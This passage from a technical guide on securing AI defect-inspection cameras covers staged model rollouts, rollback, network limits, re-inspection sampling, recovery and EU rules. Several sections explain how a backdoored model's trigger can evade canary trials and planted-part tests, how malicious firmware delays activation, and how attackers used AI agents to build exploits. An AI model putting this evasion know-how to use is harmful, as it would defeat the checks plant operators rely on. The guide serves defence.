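Five cameras need about eight days to reach 39 camera-days. Even then, the count has only about a 50% chance of being below the limit, because random variation can also raise it. For a 90% chance, the plant needs about 78 camera-days, or 16 days with five cameras. A smaller loss, such as a fall in detection from 98% to 97%, would take about 2,480 camera-days to show, which is more than 12 days on all 200 cameras.

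These figures assume a stable defect rate. If better castings reduced the share of defective parts from 0.50% to 0.46%, rejects would also fall by about four per camera per day. The plant should therefore compare the canaries with cameras running the old model on the same kind of part over the same days.

Sending known bad parts past the canaries is much faster. A model that detects 98% of bad parts should catch about 196 of 200, and three standard deviations below that is 190. A model that detects 90% would catch 190 or more less than once in 100 tries. One camera can inspect 200 parts in about half an hour, and the test also covers the lighting, the signal to the PLC and the arm that removes rejects. Someone has to collect the bad parts that get through, so it helps to mark them where the camera can't see.

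If a fault affects only one camera in 20, five canaries chosen at random have a 23% chance of including an affected camera. The canaries should therefore cover every hardware revision and both kinds of part, housings and castings. Placing five canaries on five lines gives a better test than placing them all on one, but a crash could then stop all five lines. The best candidates are lines where workers can inspect by hand for a few hours.

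### Larger waves

After the canaries, the plant updates 20 more cameras, then 60, then the remaining 115. The waiting times in the table give the first wave 40 camera-days and the second 60, enough for each wave to provide its own evidence. The fleet manager should pause the rollout automatically if a camera fails to report back after an update, because a crashed camera cannot report the crash.

An intruder who controls the fleet manager can send an update to every camera at once. The plant can make this harder by signing a separate manifest for each wave that lists the serial numbers of that wave's cameras. The other cameras will then refuse the update until an engineer signs a manifest that includes them. This works only if the cameras check their own serial numbers against the manifest and the signing key is not on the fleet manager.

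CISA and its partners also advise plants to decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before they switch back to one without AI. For these cameras, the fallback might be older inspection software with fixed rules, or people inspecting products at the end of the line.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

The best-known example of an unstaged release involved no attacker. CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon program monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company released a routine configuration update that crashed Windows computers running Falcon (CrowdStrike, 2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices were affected, and Microsoft estimated 8.5 million. The failure disrupted airlines, banks and health services around the world, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root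 cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input. The update contained rules for recognising a type of attack. The definition of these rules listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed because every test and earlier release had used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so the program never needed the value. One of the new rules did need it, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

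CrowdStrike had tested the rule type under heavy load and had released several files that used it without trouble. It also ran each new file through an automatic checker, which wrongly assumed that the program would supply 21 inputs. The plant's test set could fail in the same way if it contained thousands of cracks but none beside a bolt hole.

CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages. It withdrew the faulty one after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had it. The fault appeared soon after a computer loaded the file, so a small canary group would probably have revealed it within the hour.

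CrowdStrike now runs canary tests, then releases each update to successively larger groups of computers. Between groups it waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and performance, and it can withdraw the file if something goes wrong. Customers can now choose when and where to install these updates. The company also added tests that use a real value for every input, and a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list.

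The file that caused the failure was configuration data, and CrowdStrike stressed that it was neither program code nor a driver. A plant that releases firmware in stages but sends new defect thresholds to all 200 cameras at once risks the same kind of failure.

Recovery was slow because Falcon loads early in the start-up process. Many computers crashed at every restart before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the usual number were online again by 29 July, ten days later.

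### Two slots and automatic return

A device with two-slot installation can often recover from such a crash without a technician. It has room for two complete copies of its software and always keeps one that is known to work. An update from version 12 to version 13 goes like this:

1. The camera runs version 12 from slot A and writes version 13 to slot B.
2. It checks the signature on version 13, marks slot B as "on trial" and restarts.
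3. The bootloader starts slot B and counts the attempt. A watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the camera unless the software keeps resetting it, deals with a freeze.
4. If version 13 finds the image sensor, reaches the PLC and gives the right answers for a few stored pictures, the camera marks slot B as good.
5. If version 13 fails three times, the bootloader starts slot A again.

Each slot should also hold its own copy of the settings. If both versions read the same faulty settings file, both will crash.

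The plant can use automatic rollback more freely for models than for firmware. The reference page *Edge ML & Inference* recommends switching back to the old model file automatically when accuracy drops, because the swap has no side effects. New firmware may have changed the bootloader, the disk layout or stored settings that the old firmware can't read, so an operator should decide whether to roll back. Firmware makers can reduce this problem by delaying irreversible changes until the new version has passed its trial.

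Returning to an old model can leave a camera with the wrong threshold if the threshold is stored separately. Suppose version 13 gives higher scores and an engineer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to match. If the camera then returns to version 12 but keeps 0.7, it will pass every defective part that version 12 scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The threshold and the model should therefore be in one signed package. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis similarly recommend recording in the manifest which data the publisher used to set a threshold.

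Automatic rollback also lets an attacker force a camera back to an older model, because smearing oil on the lens can lower its measured accuracy. A sensible rule is to let a single camera roll back automatically but require an engineer's approval if several would do so on the same day.

Two slots seem to conflict with the version counter. Raising it to 13 on installation would rule out a return to version 12, but never raising it would let an attacker install version 8. The solution is to wait:

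| Moment | Lowest version the camera accepts | Can it return to version 12? | Can an attacker install version 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 12 | Already running it | No |
| Version 13 on trial | 12 | Yes | No |
| After the plant confirms version 13 | 13 | No | No |

Similarly, the start-up software on Android phones raises the stored number only after the new version has started successfully. A camera needs a longer trial, because a model can start normally and still miss scratches. The plant could raise the counters with a signed command after full release.

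During the trial, an attacker could still force a return to version 12. That is acceptable if version 12 merely works less well, but not if it has a serious security flaw. Some makers use a separate security number that rises only when a release closes such a flaw. Versions 12 and 13 might both have security number 4, so the camera can switch between them. If version 14 closes a serious flaw, it gets number 5. Once version 14 has passed a short trial, the camera refuses any version with number 4.

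### What staging misses

A trial may end before a backdoored model's trigger ever appears. Suppose the trigger is a mark that appears by chance on one part in a million. The number of parts, N, that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ = 0.95, so N ≈ 3 million

Five cameras inspect 50,000 parts a day, so they would need 60 days to inspect 3 million. Updating all 200 cameras would shorten this to a day and a half, but it would also install the backdoor on every camera.

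Even this estimate is optimistic, because a trigger that makes the camera pass a part has a visible effect only when the part is defective, and only one part in 200 is. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger take effect, the plant would need to inspect about 600 million parts, which would take five cameras almost 33 years.

An attacker who controls the trigger can avoid using it until the trial is over, so the trial can miss the backdoor however large the sample is. The plant can add likely triggers to the test set, such as paint dots, stickers and stamped codes on defective parts, but it has to guess what the attacker chose. Backdoor scanners have weaknesses, but they don't depend on the trigger appearing during the trial.

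Malicious firmware can also stay inactive at first, because it can read the clock, count restarts or look up the camera's serial number. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, longer than the eight-day canary trial in the table. Delaying an attack is harder with a model file that contains only numbers, because its only input is normally the picture and it has no access to the date.

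Engineers can set the clock on a test camera months ahead and watch for new network connections, but this will not expose malware that activates after a set number of inspected parts. Choosing different canaries each time prevents an attacker from learning which serial numbers to avoid. The plant should also distribute the update itself, because a compromised supplier that serves the cameras directly could send the canaries a clean file and the other 195 a harmful one.

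### Patching fast or waiting

When an update fixes a security flaw, a long trial leaves the devices still waiting for it vulnerable. Releasing the fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. This used to take a specialist days or weeks, but AI has made it considerably faster.

The clearest case involves PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Its maker published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, reports that four days later a probably Russian-speaking attacker had AI agents download the versions from before and after the fix, compare them and write an attack. The agents broke into the first real victim just under four hours after starting. The next morning they reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

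The attacker compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, 13 of them in manufacturing, energy and utilities. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an investigation of the same campaign, concludes that the techniques were familiar and that AI mattered mainly because it saved human effort. An organisation that installed the fix within four days would have escaped, but one that spent eight days testing it on a canary group would not have if its server was reachable from the internet.

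Sometimes even four days is too long to wait before updating. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. Widespread activity followed soon after the release. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour of what it was about. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for a venture capital firm, Amazon's security chief CJ Moses questions repair deadlines of 7 or 30 days because attackers can act sooner.

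There is less evidence from factory equipment, but it supports the same conclusion. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped plan attacks on PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports on newly discovered flaws in the software of connected devices. Each flaw found this way means another fix for a plant to test and install.

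Critics of the race to patch accept that attackers have become faster but doubt that plants can keep up. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* argues that owners have never been able to patch control systems as fast as attackers move, and that they should first make these systems unreachable from the internet, where the search company Censys counted 134,000 industrial control hosts. It also cites a CISA alert of 30 November, which found that AI attack tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but exploit the same weaknesses as before. Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, reports that Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec similarly advises organisations to assume that attackers will exploit a flaw before it can be fixed.

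Even organisations with no production lines to protect are slow to fix security flaws. Paubox, an email-security company, reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting rose to 43 days in 2025.

Installing a fix is usually a small part of what it costs a factory. If an update takes a camera out of service for 15 minutes, about 104 parts go uninspected, or about 21,000 across all 200 cameras in the plant. The plant can avoid most of these missed inspections by updating during a planned stop. A faulty update that disables all the cameras for an eight-hour shift affects about 667,000 parts. Makers of medicines and medical devices may also have to repeat and document their validation before selling anything the updated cameras have inspected.

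A rough calculation shows when installing a fix without testing it is worth the risk. Suppose an untested fix has a 2% chance of stopping the plant for one shift, while a successful attack would stop it for ten. The expected loss from installing the fix immediately is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 shifts. The expected loss from waiting is greater if the chance of such an attack during the wait exceeds 0.02/10, or 0.2%. That chance may well exceed 0.2% within days of a flaw being published for a fleet manager that anyone on the internet can reach, but probably not for a camera on a closed network, which an attacker can reach only after breaking into something else.

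Waiting also helps against brief substitutions like those on AOMEI's update servers. The PaperCut case calls for installing the update quickly, so a single waiting period for all updates would be wrong for one of them.

### Separate schedules for fixes and models

The US government has adopted different deadlines for different risks. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a fix and an attack. It asks four questions about each flaw:

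- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack completely?
- How much control over the system would a successful attack give them?

Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days and check for signs that someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. Less serious flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, according to Paubox. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The directive binds only US federal agencies, but the method suits factories well because it disrupts work only for the few flaws that justify it.

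A security fix also needs a different test from a new model. If the firmware changes but the model does not, the camera should give the same answers to the 11,000 stored pictures as before, though a few near-ties may change if the fix altered the GPU software. Engineers can check this in about 90 minutes, without counting rejects for 39 camera-days. They then need only a short canary trial to catch crashes and connection problems, which tend to show up early.

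A reasonable timetable for the plant might look like this:

| Update | Trial | Time to full release |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a fleet manager or gateway that people can reach from the internet | A few hours on a spare machine | 3 days; disconnect it from the internet immediately if attacks have begun |
| Security fix for camera firmware on a closed network | Stored pictures, then one camera of each type for a day, then waves | 1 to 2 weeks |
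| New model or threshold | All five stages | 2 to 4 weeks |
| New firmware features | All five stages | The next planned stop |

A plant may occasionally have to replace a model urgently, for example because the supplier has found a backdoor in it. The plant can return to a version that predates the break-in, or inspect by hand until the new model has passed its trial. Both are safer than installing an untested replacement, since whoever planted the backdoor may still have access to the supplier's training computers.

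A plant can update models and firmware on separate schedules only if suppliers deliver them separately. *Edge ML & Inference* recommends sending both through the same system but as separate release campaigns. If a camera maker combines an urgent fix and a new model in one file, the plant has to choose between installing an untested model and leaving a known flaw unfixed. A buyer can avoid this by asking for separate packages before signing the contract.

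## Limiting what a compromised device can do

A malicious model can have a valid signature, match the hash used for attestation and perform normally throughout its trial. Once it runs on an inspection camera, the damage it can do depends on which systems the camera can reach and whether anything else checks the model's decisions. A plant can limit the camera's access and add such checks without knowing how the attacker got in.

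### Four questions about one camera

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests choosing one real device and answering four questions about it. For one of the plant's 200 cameras, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the device decide autonomously? | Whether each of 10,000 parts a day passes. Nobody looks at the parts it passes. |
| What inputs influence those decisions? | The picture, the lighting, the pulse that triggers the picture, the model, the threshold and the firmware |
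| What happens if it fails or an attacker compromises it? | If it stops, parts pile up or go uninspected. If it passes everything, 50 defective parts leave each day instead of 1. Malware on it can also attack any machine it can reach. |
| What is the fallback? | People at the end of the line, or older inspection software with fixed rules |

The answers help the plant decide what to fix first. Where the inputs are weak, the Centre recommends better monitoring and integrity checks. Where the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, it prioritises safety mechanisms, network separation and human override. A camera that checks brake parts for cracks needs attention before one that checks housings for scratches, which can probably wait.

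A fallback that is practical for one device may not be practical for all of them. A person who needs ten seconds per part can inspect 360 parts an hour. One camera handles about 417 an hour, so two people can replace it, but replacing all 200 cameras would take about 230 people on every shift. Because a malicious update can reach every camera at once, the plant should answer the last two questions again for the whole fleet.

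### Five limits on a camera's authority

| Limit | An attack it stops | An attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The camera can send the PLC only "pass" or "fail" | Malware on the camera rewrites the PLC's program | The camera passes a cracked casting |
| The PLC checks the camera's answers against fixed limits | The camera passes every part for days | The camera passes only defective parts that carry a trigger |
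| Safety interlocks work without the model | The camera sets off the reject arm while a worker is reaching in | A defective part injures a customer months later |
| The camera has no route to the business network | Ransomware spreads from the camera to office servers | Malware spreads to other cameras on the same network segment |
| Data goes out, but nobody outside has standing access in | An intruder at a cloud service logs in to the cameras | The camera sends stolen pictures out through the permitted channel |

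The simplest way to send only "pass" or "fail" is a wire from the camera's output to the PLC's input. An intruder can change the voltage on the wire but can't use it to send the PLC a command. "Pass" should require a positive voltage, so that a dead camera or a cut cable does not pass parts. The wire can't carry defect scores and pictures as a network protocol would, but the camera can send those to a database that has no control over the machines. The wire does not protect the PLC if the camera also has a network connection to it.

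The PLC can then apply some rules of its own. It can demand one answer for each part within 500 milliseconds, and require the signal to return to zero between parts, so that a signal stuck at "pass" counts as a fault. It can also raise an alarm if a camera passes too many parts in a row. A healthy camera rejects 0.689% of parts, so the chance that it passes the next 2,000 is:

(1 − 0.00689)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000001, or one in a million

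The plant rejects about 13,800 parts a day, and each reject starts a new run, so this rule would cause a false alarm about once every ten weeks. If a camera began passing every part, the rule would catch it in just under five hours, after about 10 defective parts had got through.

An attacker who knew the rule could make the camera reject 69 random parts a day while passing nearly all the defective ones. Checking the rejected parts would reveal this. About 71% of the parts a healthy camera rejects are defective, so if someone checks ten of them, the chance that all ten are good is about four in a million.

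Someone who can change the PLC's program can remove these rules, so the fleet manager should have no access to it. CISA and its partners advise particular caution where AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or differs from another sensor's.

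Protecting workers requires an even simpler control, such as a switch that cuts power to the reject arm whenever someone opens the guard door, whatever the camera or the PLC sends. The Canadian guidance gives emergency stops and spring-return valves as other examples of controls that do not rely on the AI.

An interlock that is a programmable computer offers less protection. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. A physical key switch that should have blocked changes to the controllers' program was in the wrong position. The attack was discovered because an error made the controllers shut down the plant.

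### Keeping the camera away from other machines

S-RM's *Camera off* (2025), an account by the security consultancy that investigated the case, describes how the ransomware group Akira used a webcam to get around a company's defences. The group broke in through the company's remote-access system and tried to run ransomware on a Windows server, but security software quarantined the file. Akira then found a vulnerable webcam on the same network. The webcam ran Linux and had no security software, so the group used it to run Linux ransomware that encrypted files across the network.

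A separate camera network with no route to the servers would have blocked this method, but an infected camera could still attack others on that network. On one shared segment, 200 cameras form 19,900 pairs (200 × 199/2), and inspection does not require any pair to communicate.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with partner agencies in January 2026, therefore recommends dividing networks further. One of its examples is a sensor that may communicate only with its own controller. An inspection camera needs to reach slightly more machines, perhaps the PLC, the fleet manager and the attestation server, and the network switch can block all its other traffic. The fleet manager then becomes the most attractive target because it is one of the few machines that can still reach every camera.

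The NCSC also says plants should separate obsolete products only as a temporary measure and set a timeline for replacing them. That applies to the older Cognex cameras whose flaws will not get patches. A firewall makes those flaws harder to reach, but a plant that relies on it for another ten years has only one layer of protection.

### Sending data out without letting anyone in

Engineers and suppliers often want production data outside the plant, for example to train the next model. CISA and its partners suggest passing the data through an intermediary as an alternative to pushing it out directly. The NCSC describes this arrangement for the historian, the plant's database of measurements. The plant copies the historian's data to a second historian in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network between the plant and the outside world. Business systems query the copy, so they never connect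 to the original.

The NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the plant, so that the firewall does not have to accept incoming ones. This stops an outsider from connecting to a camera directly, but an outgoing connection can still bring a malicious file back. AOMEI's customers received the backdoor this way when they contacted the update server.

A data diode, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, blocks even replies to the data a device sends out. It also blocks genuine updates, which a technician then has to carry in, perhaps on an infected laptop. The NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. A compromised camera can still send pictures of an unreleased product out through it. The plant can reduce this risk by limiting how much each camera may send and checking where the data goes.

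### Suppliers who need remote access

A reasonable objection to network separation is that working plants often fail to achieve it. 三村 (2026), in *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク*, reports on an analysis by the security company Forescout of 47,700 network segments at 209 organisations. Only 13% of the segments with OT devices contained no other kind of device. In *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, the industrial-security company Dragos says it found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its service reports.

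Part of the reason is that suppliers need to diagnose faults and install updates, often from another country, and a plant that is losing production will not wait two days for a technician to fly in. Some plants also prefer to leave updates to the supplier. In Control Design's *OT edge defense-in-depth can secure AI models against cyber attacks* (2025), Samuel Prescott, a product manager at the automation company Emerson, says that keeping open-source AI software up to date takes constant effort and that suppliers can test updates before releasing them. Emerson sells this kind of service, but his point is fair, especially for a small plant.

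Remote access is nevertheless dangerous. In a survey of more than 330 industrial-security professionals, reported in SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), unauthorised external access accounted for half of the reported incidents. Only 13% of organisations had fully introduced advanced controls such as recording remote sessions or approving them in real time. The intruders often came in through third-party remote maintenance, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, which covers the same survey. The SANS Institute says much of the exposure dates from changes that companies made during the pandemic.

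A plant can give a supplier access without a permanent connection to the whole network. The NCSC recommends that suppliers connect to an intermediary in the DMZ, which relays the session to one machine, and that the plant open the connection only when someone needs it. If a supplier works on the cameras for four hours a month, the connection is open about 0.5% of the time. A thief with the supplier's password would have to use it during those hours or persuade someone at the plant to open the connection.

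Even with this arrangement, malware on the supplier's computer can use a session that the plant has approved. The intermediary is also an obvious target. According to Dragos' *Launched*, an announcement of the company's 2026 annual review, 73% of the incidents Dragos has ever responded to involved compromised credentials for a VPN (an encrypted connection into a network) or a jump host, the kind of computer that relays such sessions. The intermediary therefore needs strong login checks and fast security fixes.

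The objection is a good reason not to rely on network separation alone, but separation is still worth keeping. An engineer can also test how well a plant's network is divided by plugging a laptop into a camera's network socket and checking which other machines respond.

### Re-inspecting one passed part in 500

None of these limits stops a camera from passing a defective part, so someone has to look at some of the parts it passed. If all 200 cameras pass every part, 10,000 defective parts leave the plant each day. Suppose the plant re-inspects one passed part in 500:

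- parts re-inspected: 2,000,000/500 = 4,000 a day
- defective parts found if every camera passes everything: 10,000/500 = 20 a day
- defective parts found normally: 200/500 = 0.4 a day

Finding 20 instead of 0.4 would alert the plant on the first day. At ten seconds per part, the work takes about 11 hours a day, shared among the staff. Smaller attacks take longer to show up:

| What the attacker changes | Extra defective parts a day | Average time until the sample includes one |
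|---|---|---|
| All 200 cameras pass everything | About 9,800 | About 1 hour |
| All 200 cameras miss five more defects each | 1,000 | 12 hours |
| One camera passes everything | About 49 | About 10 days |
| One camera misses five more defects | 5 | 100 days |

A single compromised camera is also hard to identify, because healthy cameras miss defects too. In ten days, the sample will contain about four defective parts passed by the other 199 cameras and one passed by the compromised camera. The plant should therefore record which camera passed each part. Whenever a defective part appears in the sample, a technician can test the camera that passed it with 20 parts known to be defective, which takes about three minutes. A healthy camera will catch nearly all of them, so a camera that passes every part will be easy to distinguish.

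The re-inspection has to be independent of the camera. Inspectors should examine the part itself, because malicious firmware could save a picture of a good part in place of the actual image. A person or another machine should choose the sample after the camera has classified the parts, because firmware that could predict the sample could classify only those parts correctly. CISA and its partners similarly advise training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

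They also advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If the inspectors wrongly reject 1% of good parts, they will set aside about 40 good parts a day. In normal times, only about one in 100 of the parts they set aside will be defective, an average of 0.4 a day. A second person should therefore confirm each finding before anyone blames a camera.

### Planting known defective parts

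If a camera is passing every part, the plant can find it much sooner by putting known defective parts on the line without warning. With one planted part per camera per day, that camera would fail on the first day rather than after ten days. Healthy cameras miss 2% of defects, so they would let through about four of the 200 planted parts each day. Sending five more defective parts past any camera that missed one would show whether it is healthy, because a healthy camera would miss all five only about three times in a billion. Someone has to remove the planted parts before they reach a customer.

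A backdoored model could pass this test every day, because it correctly rejects defective parts that lack the trigger. As with the fixed test set, marking some of the planted parts helps only if the mark happens to match the trigger. Malicious firmware could also learn to recognise the planted parts if the plant used the same 50 every week, so fresh ones from the reject bin are better.

Random re-inspection has a better chance against a trigger, because the sample comes from the parts the attacker wants to get through. If the attacker marks five defective castings per camera per day on all 200 cameras, the sample will contain about two of them a day. With only one camera affected, the first marked casting will take 100 days on average to appear in the sample. For parts whose failure could kill someone, such as brake components, the plant may need a different kind of test on every part, such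 as ultrasound, which a dot of paint is unlikely to fool.

### Isolating the cameras and inspecting without them

The alarm might come from re-inspection, a failed attestation report or an unexpected network connection. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends isolating devices automatically when they cross a set threshold. Automatic isolation is sensible for one camera, but it could let an attacker who triggers 200 alarms stop the whole plant. An engineer should decide whether the system isolates more than a few devices.

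A technician should disconnect a suspect camera from the network but leave it switched on at first, since malware that exists only in memory disappears when the power goes off. The PLC should stop accepting the camera's results and send the parts it inspects to a holding area. If the problem seems to come from one supplier, the plant can close that supplier's connection and keep the others open. The NCSC points out that the plant must then be able to get support on site, which the contract should cover.

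The fallback that production now depends on can be older inspection software that uses fixed rules, such as looking for dark lines on a bright surface, instead of a trained model. This software is safe to run on the same camera if the attacker changed only the model file. If the firmware may be compromised, the software needs a clean camera, because malicious firmware can alter its results too.

Many plants do not know how long they could run without their usual systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a SANS survey of 696 industrial practitioners, in which only 15% said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours and 40% did not know. In a smaller sample of security leaders, all who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the whole business network. Yet only 58% of the leaders' OT exercises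 required the participation of plant managers and front-line staff, who would have to do the work by hand.

Staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the ability to work without it, CISA and its partners warn. A plant could switch off one line's camera for an hour each month and have people inspect the parts instead. This would keep staff in practice and show how many people the fallback needs.

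### Reloading the cameras and replacing keys

The plant should rebuild the fleet manager before the cameras, because a compromised fleet manager may reinfect them. The plant should then reload each camera's firmware, model and settings from a copy made before the break-in and kept offline. A technician should check the files' hashes on a separate computer. The spare copy in the camera's second slot can't be trusted, since malware controlling the camera could have changed it. At 15 minutes per camera, one technician would need 50 hours for all 200. If the attacker changed the earliest start-up code or added hardware, reloading will not help, and the plant has to replace the camera.

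The plant should immediately cancel the cameras' passwords and network certificates, the supplier's remote login and any signing key that the intruder could have used. It should install new keys and passwords on a camera only after cleaning it, because any remaining malware could steal them.

Recovery can take a long time. In the 2025 SANS survey, organisations contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours, but 19% took more than a month to fix. Planning and testing seem to help. Zorz reports that 46% of organisations that test their recovery plans every year and include OT in their wider continuity plans expect to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and better-run companies may simply be more likely to test.

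### Tracing and recalling parts

After cleaning the cameras, the plant still has to deal with the parts that have already shipped. Suppose one camera passed all 100,000 parts it inspected over ten days before the plant noticed, and about 500 of them were defective. If the plant recorded which camera inspected each serial number, it can recall those 100,000. If it knows only the dates, it has to consider recalling all 20 million parts it made in that time.

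The record should also include the time, the decision and the model's hash, and it should be stored on a computer that the camera can't alter. The Canadian guidance asks for tamper-resistant logs of what an AI system did and when people intervened.

Stored pictures can make the recall much smaller. At 5 megabytes each, 100,000 pictures take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one inexpensive disk. The plant can run a clean model on them:

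- defective parts found: 500 × 0.98 = 490
- good parts wrongly rejected: 99,500 × 0.002 = 199
- parts to recall: 490 + 199 = 689

About 10 defective parts would remain with customers. That may be acceptable for scratched housings but not for cracked brake parts, so in that case the plant should recall all 100,000. It should also recall them all if the attacker controlled the camera's firmware, because the stored pictures may then be false.

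## Who must secure the update: law, standards and contracts

As of December 2026, the law only partly settles which company should have prevented an attack that leads to a recall. EU law already requires suppliers to report attacks on their products, but most of its rules on secure updates don't apply until December 2027, and the United States has no general equivalent. For the cameras now on the production line, most of the plant's rights come from its contracts.

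### Four companies and the gaps between them

CISA and its partners advise plants to define each party's responsibilities with the AI system's maker, the equipment supplier and the integrator. A sensible division would look like this:

| Party | Duties | What goes wrong without a clear agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Sign firmware, fix flaws, state when support ends | Support ends after 5 years and the camera runs for 15 |
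| Model supplier | Sign the trained model, record the data and tools behind it, warn of faults | The supplier refuses to disclose what it used |
| Integrator | Convert the model, set the thresholds, document both | Nobody signs the converted file |
| Plant | Test and approve updates, limit the camera's access, keep a fallback | Each supplier assumes that another one tested the update |

The converted file is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a specialist firm sells a signed scratch detector, and the integrator converts it on a laptop and copies it to the cameras. The specialist's promises cover the original file and the camera maker's cover the camera as sold, so if malware on the laptop altered the model, both can truthfully deny responsibility. The contract should name the company that signs the final file and require it to keep the record linking that file to the original.

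### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as evaluating workers |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

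Only the first row is in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act dates.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, wherever the manufacturer is based. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within one month of the fuller notification for an incident.

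An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into a product or a customer's network, so a hijacked update server qualifies. If OPSSHIELD sells cPGuard in the EU, it had to warn the authorities within a day of discovering November's fake update. The known attacks on AOMEI's servers happened before the reporting duty began. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but the CRA sets no deadline in hours for this.

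The reporting duties apply to products of any age. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that these duties continue after support ends, but the duty to fix flaws does not. A plant with old cameras may therefore learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw that nobody is required to fix. This interpretation comes from European Commission guidance of July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

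From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to:

- distribute updates securely and provide security fixes without delay, normally free of charge
- deliver security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible
- protect programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, which would include a camera's defect threshold
- sell products without known exploitable flaws
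- keep each security update available for at least ten years

Under the CRA, security updates install automatically by default where appropriate, and users can opt out. The Act's preamble exempts industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations, so the plant can keep its staged rollout.

The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Five years of support would be hard to justify for a camera that typically runs for 15. But manufacturers may consider their competitors' support periods, so short support could persist if the whole industry offers it.

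These rules will not apply to the 200 cameras already in the plant unless someone substantially modifies them. The rules go by the date each individual camera is sold, even if its product line is older. If a maker wants to keep selling an old design in the EU after December 2027, such as that of the Cognex cameras whose flaws will not get patches, it will have to make the design comply.

The rules fit models less well than firmware. The CRA defines software as computer code, and a file containing only weights may not meet that definition if a supplier sells it separately. A plant that trains a model for its own cameras has no manufacturer's duties under the CRA because it is not selling anything. It may have duties under another EU law, NIS 2, which requires medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as vehicles, machinery and electronics to manage security risks from their suppliers.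 The details vary by country because national laws put NIS 2 into effect.

### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which protects people near a machine, will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the Swedish research institute RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* (2026). Under the text on EUR-Lex, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed, and must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings. The Spanish trade magazine Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that this evidence must cover authorised changes too.

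Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could cause a hazard, and keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. That log would help an investigator determine when a malicious update arrived. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the European standard EN 50742 offers a way to meet these requirements.

A model that looks for scratches is not safety software, but if its camera starts a reject arm, the machine's manufacturer must ensure that a compromised camera cannot make the arm injure someone. The manufacturer is often the integrator, but it can also be the plant if the plant builds a production line for its own use or changes one in a way that creates a new danger.

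### When an inspection model is high-risk

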